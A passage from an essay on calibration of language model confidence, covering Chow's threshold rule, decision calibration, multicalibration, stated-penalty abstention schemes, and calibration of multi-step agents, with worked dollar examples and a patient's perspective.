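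Cho and Koshiyama add the probabilities a model gives for success and failure, and call a total above 100% optimism and a total below it pessimism. The total doesn't support those labels, because swapping the two probabilities wouldn't change it. A total of 110% shows that the model overstated at least one of the two, but not which. In another of their tests, probabilities should have moved steadily in one direction as the evidence grew stronger. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, broke this rule in 27 to 47% of cases.

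Similar conflicts appear in formal logic. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, asked models to write proofs that a program could check and to judge individual steps. In their own proofs, models often used invalid steps that they rejected when shown them alone. The program can also determine which of the two judgments was wrong.

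Confidence usually has no such checker. These studies measured miscalibration by difficulty, question type and language in the models they tested, as well as incoherence between related confidences, even if some of the 31% has other causes. Neither finding shows how far a model's confidence is from the right figure on a single question. If a model's probabilities of success and failure add up to 110%, it might have overstated success by 10 points, failure by 10 points, or each by 5. LifeEval can give the error for a single question only because a life table supplies the probability, and that table is based on counts of other people.

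## What does a person need who must act on one answer?

When a model gives a patient a drug dose with 95% confidence, the patient must choose whether to take that dose or ask a pharmacist first. A good calibration score can't show how far off the 95% is for this question. How accurate the confidence must be depends on what the patient could gain or lose.

### When to accept an answer

Suppose accepting a right answer gains G, accepting a wrong one loses L, and abstaining (not relying on the answer) costs C. If the answer has probability p of being right, accepting it gains pG − (1 − p)L on average. This beats abstaining when

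p > (L − C) / (L + G).

Engineers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who analysed the choice between answering and abstaining in 1970. For someone who stakes $19 to win $1 and can abstain for free, the threshold is 19/20, or 95%. If abstaining costs $1, the threshold falls to 90%.

The rule uses the probability that the answer is right, but a user usually has only the model's confidence. If answers given 95% confidence are right 70% of the time, the $19 bet loses an average of $5 per decision (0.7 × $1 − 0.3 × $19 = −$5).

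Gaps of this size occur in practice. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) tested models on questions from a prediction market. Claude Opus 4.5 made 20 predictions with at least 90% confidence, averaging 94.6%, and 14 were right. Twenty predictions give only a rough estimate. The gap that Sánchez found for GPT-5.6-sol, between 98.5% confidence and 82.9% accuracy, is smaller, but someone who made the $19 bet on all those answers would still lose an average of $2.42 per answer while expecting to win 70 cents. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that many models were also miscalibrated, and often overconfident, when they supplied missing steps in proofs. They warn that simply applying a threshold to a model's stated confidence is therefore unreliable.

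### Why the average can be enough

Suppose a company makes the same bet thousands of times, on questions from the same mix as the test, and knows nothing about each answer except the model's confidence in it. If that confidence is calibrated on average, the company can treat it as the true probability and apply Chow's rule. No other rule that uses only the confidence can do better on average.

Gopalan and Hu prove this for any set of actions and payoffs. Their proof groups the questions by confidence. The company can't tell one 70% answer from another, so it can only accept them all, reject them all, or choose among them at random. Since 70% of them are right, accepting them all earns the same on average as if each had a 70% chance of being right, no matter which ones are right. Chow's rule therefore picks the better action at this confidence level. The same holds at every other level, and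 the company's total is the sum over all levels, so no other rule has a higher expected total.

Gopalan and Hu also prove the converse. If treating the confidence as the true probability is the best policy for every possible decision, the confidence must be calibrated on average.

*Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) adds a second guarantee, called "no surprises", that the average loss the company calculates from the confidences will equal the average loss it suffers. The company can therefore budget for errors in advance.

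This is the strongest case for calibration on average, and I think it succeeds for the company. The company doesn't need to know the probability of being right on any single question, so it doesn't matter that nobody can verify that probability. But the guarantee covers only comparisons between rules that use the same confidence. The table applies an even $1 bet, which has a threshold of 50%, to the earlier example of 50 easy and 50 hard questions.

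| Confidence rule | Answers accepted | Profit on the 100 mixed questions | Expected profit on 100 hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every question | All | $40 | −$20 |
| 100% on easy, 40% on hard | Easy only | $50 | $0 |

Both rules are calibrated on the mixed questions, and the company makes the best possible use of each. The company still earns more with the second because it separates easy questions from hard ones.

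Real models are never perfectly calibrated, so the size of the error matters. Gopalan and Hu show that if payoffs range from 0 to 1, someone who trusts the confidence loses on average at most twice the ECE per decision, compared with the best use of the same confidence. Higher stakes increase this loss. If a model gives every answer 96% confidence and is right 93% of the time, its ECE is only 0.03, but someone who risks $19 to win $1 on each answer loses an average of 40 cents per bet.

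### Asking only for the accuracy a decision needs

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines a model as decision calibrated for a set of decisions if people making those decisions can correctly calculate their average loss from its predictions. One such set covers the choice between answering and saying "I don't know", where the loss is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one, and a fixed amount between 0 and 1 for abstaining. Decision calibration for every such abstention loss is equivalent to ordinary calibration of the model's confidence in its top answer.

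A doctor choosing among several treatments may need more than this, because the best treatment can depend on the probability of every possible diagnosis. The data needed to calibrate all these probabilities together can grow exponentially with the number of diagnoses. Decision calibration needs far less data if the number of treatments is limited. In tests on photographs of skin lesions and on ImageNet, it led to better decisions than existing recalibration methods. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) extends the same kind of guarantee to confidence that a model expresses in words.

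Someone with a single fixed threshold may need less accuracy than ordinary calibration requires. In an example from *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), half the predictions are 40% and half are 60%, but the true frequencies could be 20% and 80%. These errors don't affect an even bet, because each prediction is on the correct side of 50%. But a person with a threshold of 70% would wrongly reject the answers predicted at 60%, which are right 80% of the time.

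A company that only wants to limit errors can also choose its threshold directly from answers already marked right or wrong. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a method for certifying that the error rate among accepted answers stays below a chosen limit. For a rough idea of the data required, suppose the company fixes a threshold, then checks 59 accepted answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 5% or more, this would happen less than 5% of the time. The certificate still covers only the average error rate over accepted answers from the same mix of questions.

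### Stating the penalty in the question

A user can also tell the model the threshold and let it decide whether to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues propose this for benchmarks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could only raise a model's score. They criticize scoring by accuracy again in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

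Kalai and colleagues propose instructing the model to answer only if its confidence is above t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 9 points at 90%, and 19 points at 95%, as in the $19 bet. They call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. Researchers can check this by comparing the model's accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, without asking it to state its confidence.

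"Why Language Models Hallucinate" concedes that matching penalties to real harms is impractical for a benchmark, because the harm depends on the problem and the user. A user asking their own question has a better idea of how much harm a mistake would do.

Stating a penalty doesn't guarantee that the model will respond to it. An earlier attempt to train one model to follow many thresholds failed, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to the training method. That method takes several attempts at each question and divides each attempt's difference from the average reward by the standard deviation of the rewards. If half the attempts are right and half are wrong, the adjusted rewards are 1 and −1 whether the penalty is 1 or 19, so the model gets no signal that the penalty has increased.

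He and colleagues removed the division and reduced the size of all rewards at high thresholds to keep training stable. These changes don't affect when answering is worthwhile. A 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions when the stated target was 10%, and on about 49% when it was 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

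### When the conditions fail

The company's guarantee depends on asking the same mix of questions as in the test. If a user asks only hard questions, the rule that assigns 70% confidence to every answer implies a profit of $40 per 100 questions, but the actual result is a loss of $20. Group calibration restores the guarantee if hard questions are one of the groups.

A model can come close to its accuracy target across pooled benchmarks and still fall far short on one of them. For their larger model, with 30 billion parameters, He and colleagues measured how far accuracy on answered questions fell below the stated target, averaged over ten targets from 0 to 90%. The shortfall was 0.1 percentage points over all eight benchmarks pooled, but 36.8 points on the obscure factual questions of SimpleQA-Verified, which implies an average accuracy of only about 9% on the questions the model chose to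 answer there. Someone who asks mainly such questions would get almost no benefit from setting a high target.

Suppose instead that the user can tell easy questions from hard ones, but the model gives both 70%. Trusting the model still earns the expected $40, but accepting only the easy answers earns $50. Zhao and colleagues (2021) consider only decision rules based on the model's confidence, and say that rules using other features of the case require tools such as multicalibration.

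The same proof works if the confidence is calibrated within every group that the user can distinguish, but the questions must be sorted by both confidence and group. A user who knows two relevant facts needs calibration on their combination. For example, a patient who knows that a drug is a rare heart drug needs confidence that is calibrated on rare heart drugs, and calibration on heart drugs and on rare drugs separately doesn't guarantee that. If users notice something that the groups don't cover, such as a mistake in the model's reasoning, they have to adjust the confidence themselves.

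Different costs are harmless if they are unrelated to the model's errors, because the guarantee holds for any payoffs. The danger is that, at the same confidence, the model may be wrong more often when mistakes are expensive. Suppose it gives 96% to two equally common kinds of question:

| Kind of question | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Accuracy | Expected profit at 96% | Actual average profit |
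|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | $1 | $19 | 99% | $0.20 | $0.80 |
| High stakes | $100 | $1,900 | 93% | $20 | −$40 |

The model is perfectly calibrated on average, and the threshold is 95% for both kinds, but a company that trusts the model's confidence loses money overall. This would not happen if the model were calibrated separately at each level of stakes.

An adversary can cause larger losses by choosing the questions. Zhao and colleagues' 2020 paper on random forecasts uses the example of a bank making loans. Calibration on average limits the bank's share of bad loans only if applicants come from the expected population. If the only applicants are people the bank would wrongly approve, every loan is bad.

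Multicalibration protects against an opponent who can recognise only the groups it covers. A better-informed opponent could ask the model thousands of questions in advance and offer bets only on those it always gets wrong with high confidence. Protection against that opponent would require either calibration on every question, with confidence equal to the model's success rate on that question, or random forecasts that leave no fixed error to exploit.

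The company's argument also assumes that each decision has a separate payoff. This assumption fails for AI agents, because an early mistake can ruin everything that follows. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can be calibrated on each kind of step and still be miscalibrated on the whole task.

Suppose an agent carries out 100 tasks of ten steps each, and a task succeeds only if every step is right. At each step, the agent is 95% confident and is right in 95 of the 100 tasks, so it makes 50 errors in total. If the errors are independent, about 60% of the tasks succeed. If all the errors fall in the same five tasks, 95% succeed, and if each error falls in a different task, only 50% do. The agent's confidence in each step is equally well calibrated in all three cases.

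Judging each step separately can also hide an earlier error, as when an agent looks up the wrong drug and then calculates its dose correctly. The useful confidence is the probability that the whole task will succeed. Lin and colleagues propose checking its calibration separately at several points in the task, which is group calibration with the stages as the groups. In their experiments with four models and tasks of up to 50 steps, pooling the stages hid overconfidence late in the task. The agents' stated confidence also did not consistently beat a simple baseline that used only the step number.

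Even a well-calibrated probability of success may not tell a person whether to interrupt an agent. Lin and colleagues argue that the decision depends on whether stepping in now would change the outcome. An agent might have a 60% chance of failing because the records it needs don't exist, and then asking it to try again wouldn't help.

### Can one person ask for more than a good average?

The company can expect to make up its losses over many bets. If it makes the $19 bet 1,000 times on independent answers that are each 96% likely to be right, it has a better than 90% chance of finishing ahead. A patient who acts on one such answer has a 4% chance of a loss that later successes won't make up for.

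That difference alone doesn't make Chow's rule wrong for the patient. If L reflects how bad the harm would be for this patient, including that it can't be undone, the threshold already accounts for the difference. But the patient can reasonably object if the hospital sets the threshold by its own losses, or uses a pooled accuracy figure that ignores what the hospital knows about the patient's question. Average accuracy could be excellent even if most of the errors fall on people who take rare drugs.

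Similarly, an insurer that charges everyone the average can balance its books while some people pay far too much. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) links accurate estimates of loss to actuarial fairness, the ideal that people's premiums should match their expected losses. It treats accurate estimates for subgroups as a middle ground between accuracy on average and accuracy for each individual.

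The patient can't reasonably demand proof that the model's confidence equals the true probability for this one question, since nobody could provide it. Zhao and colleagues warn that decision calibration likewise guarantees nothing about individual decisions. But the patient can ask the hospital to use the relevant facts it has, to check the model on groups of questions that include the patient's where there is enough data, and to say when there isn't. Many people seem to expect something similar from courts, since they are reluctant to hold Blue Bus liable based on its share of the traffic alone.

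These checks take time that the hospital could spend on other patients, so they matter most when an error would be severe and checking is quick. Suppose a wrong dose would do harm worth $10,000, a right answer is worth $10, and asking a pharmacist costs $5. Under Chow's rule, the patient should act on the model's answer without asking the pharmacist only if the model's chance of being right about this drug is above about 99.85%. If that chance is 60%, 81% or 95%, the patient should ask, and doesn't need to know which figure is correct.
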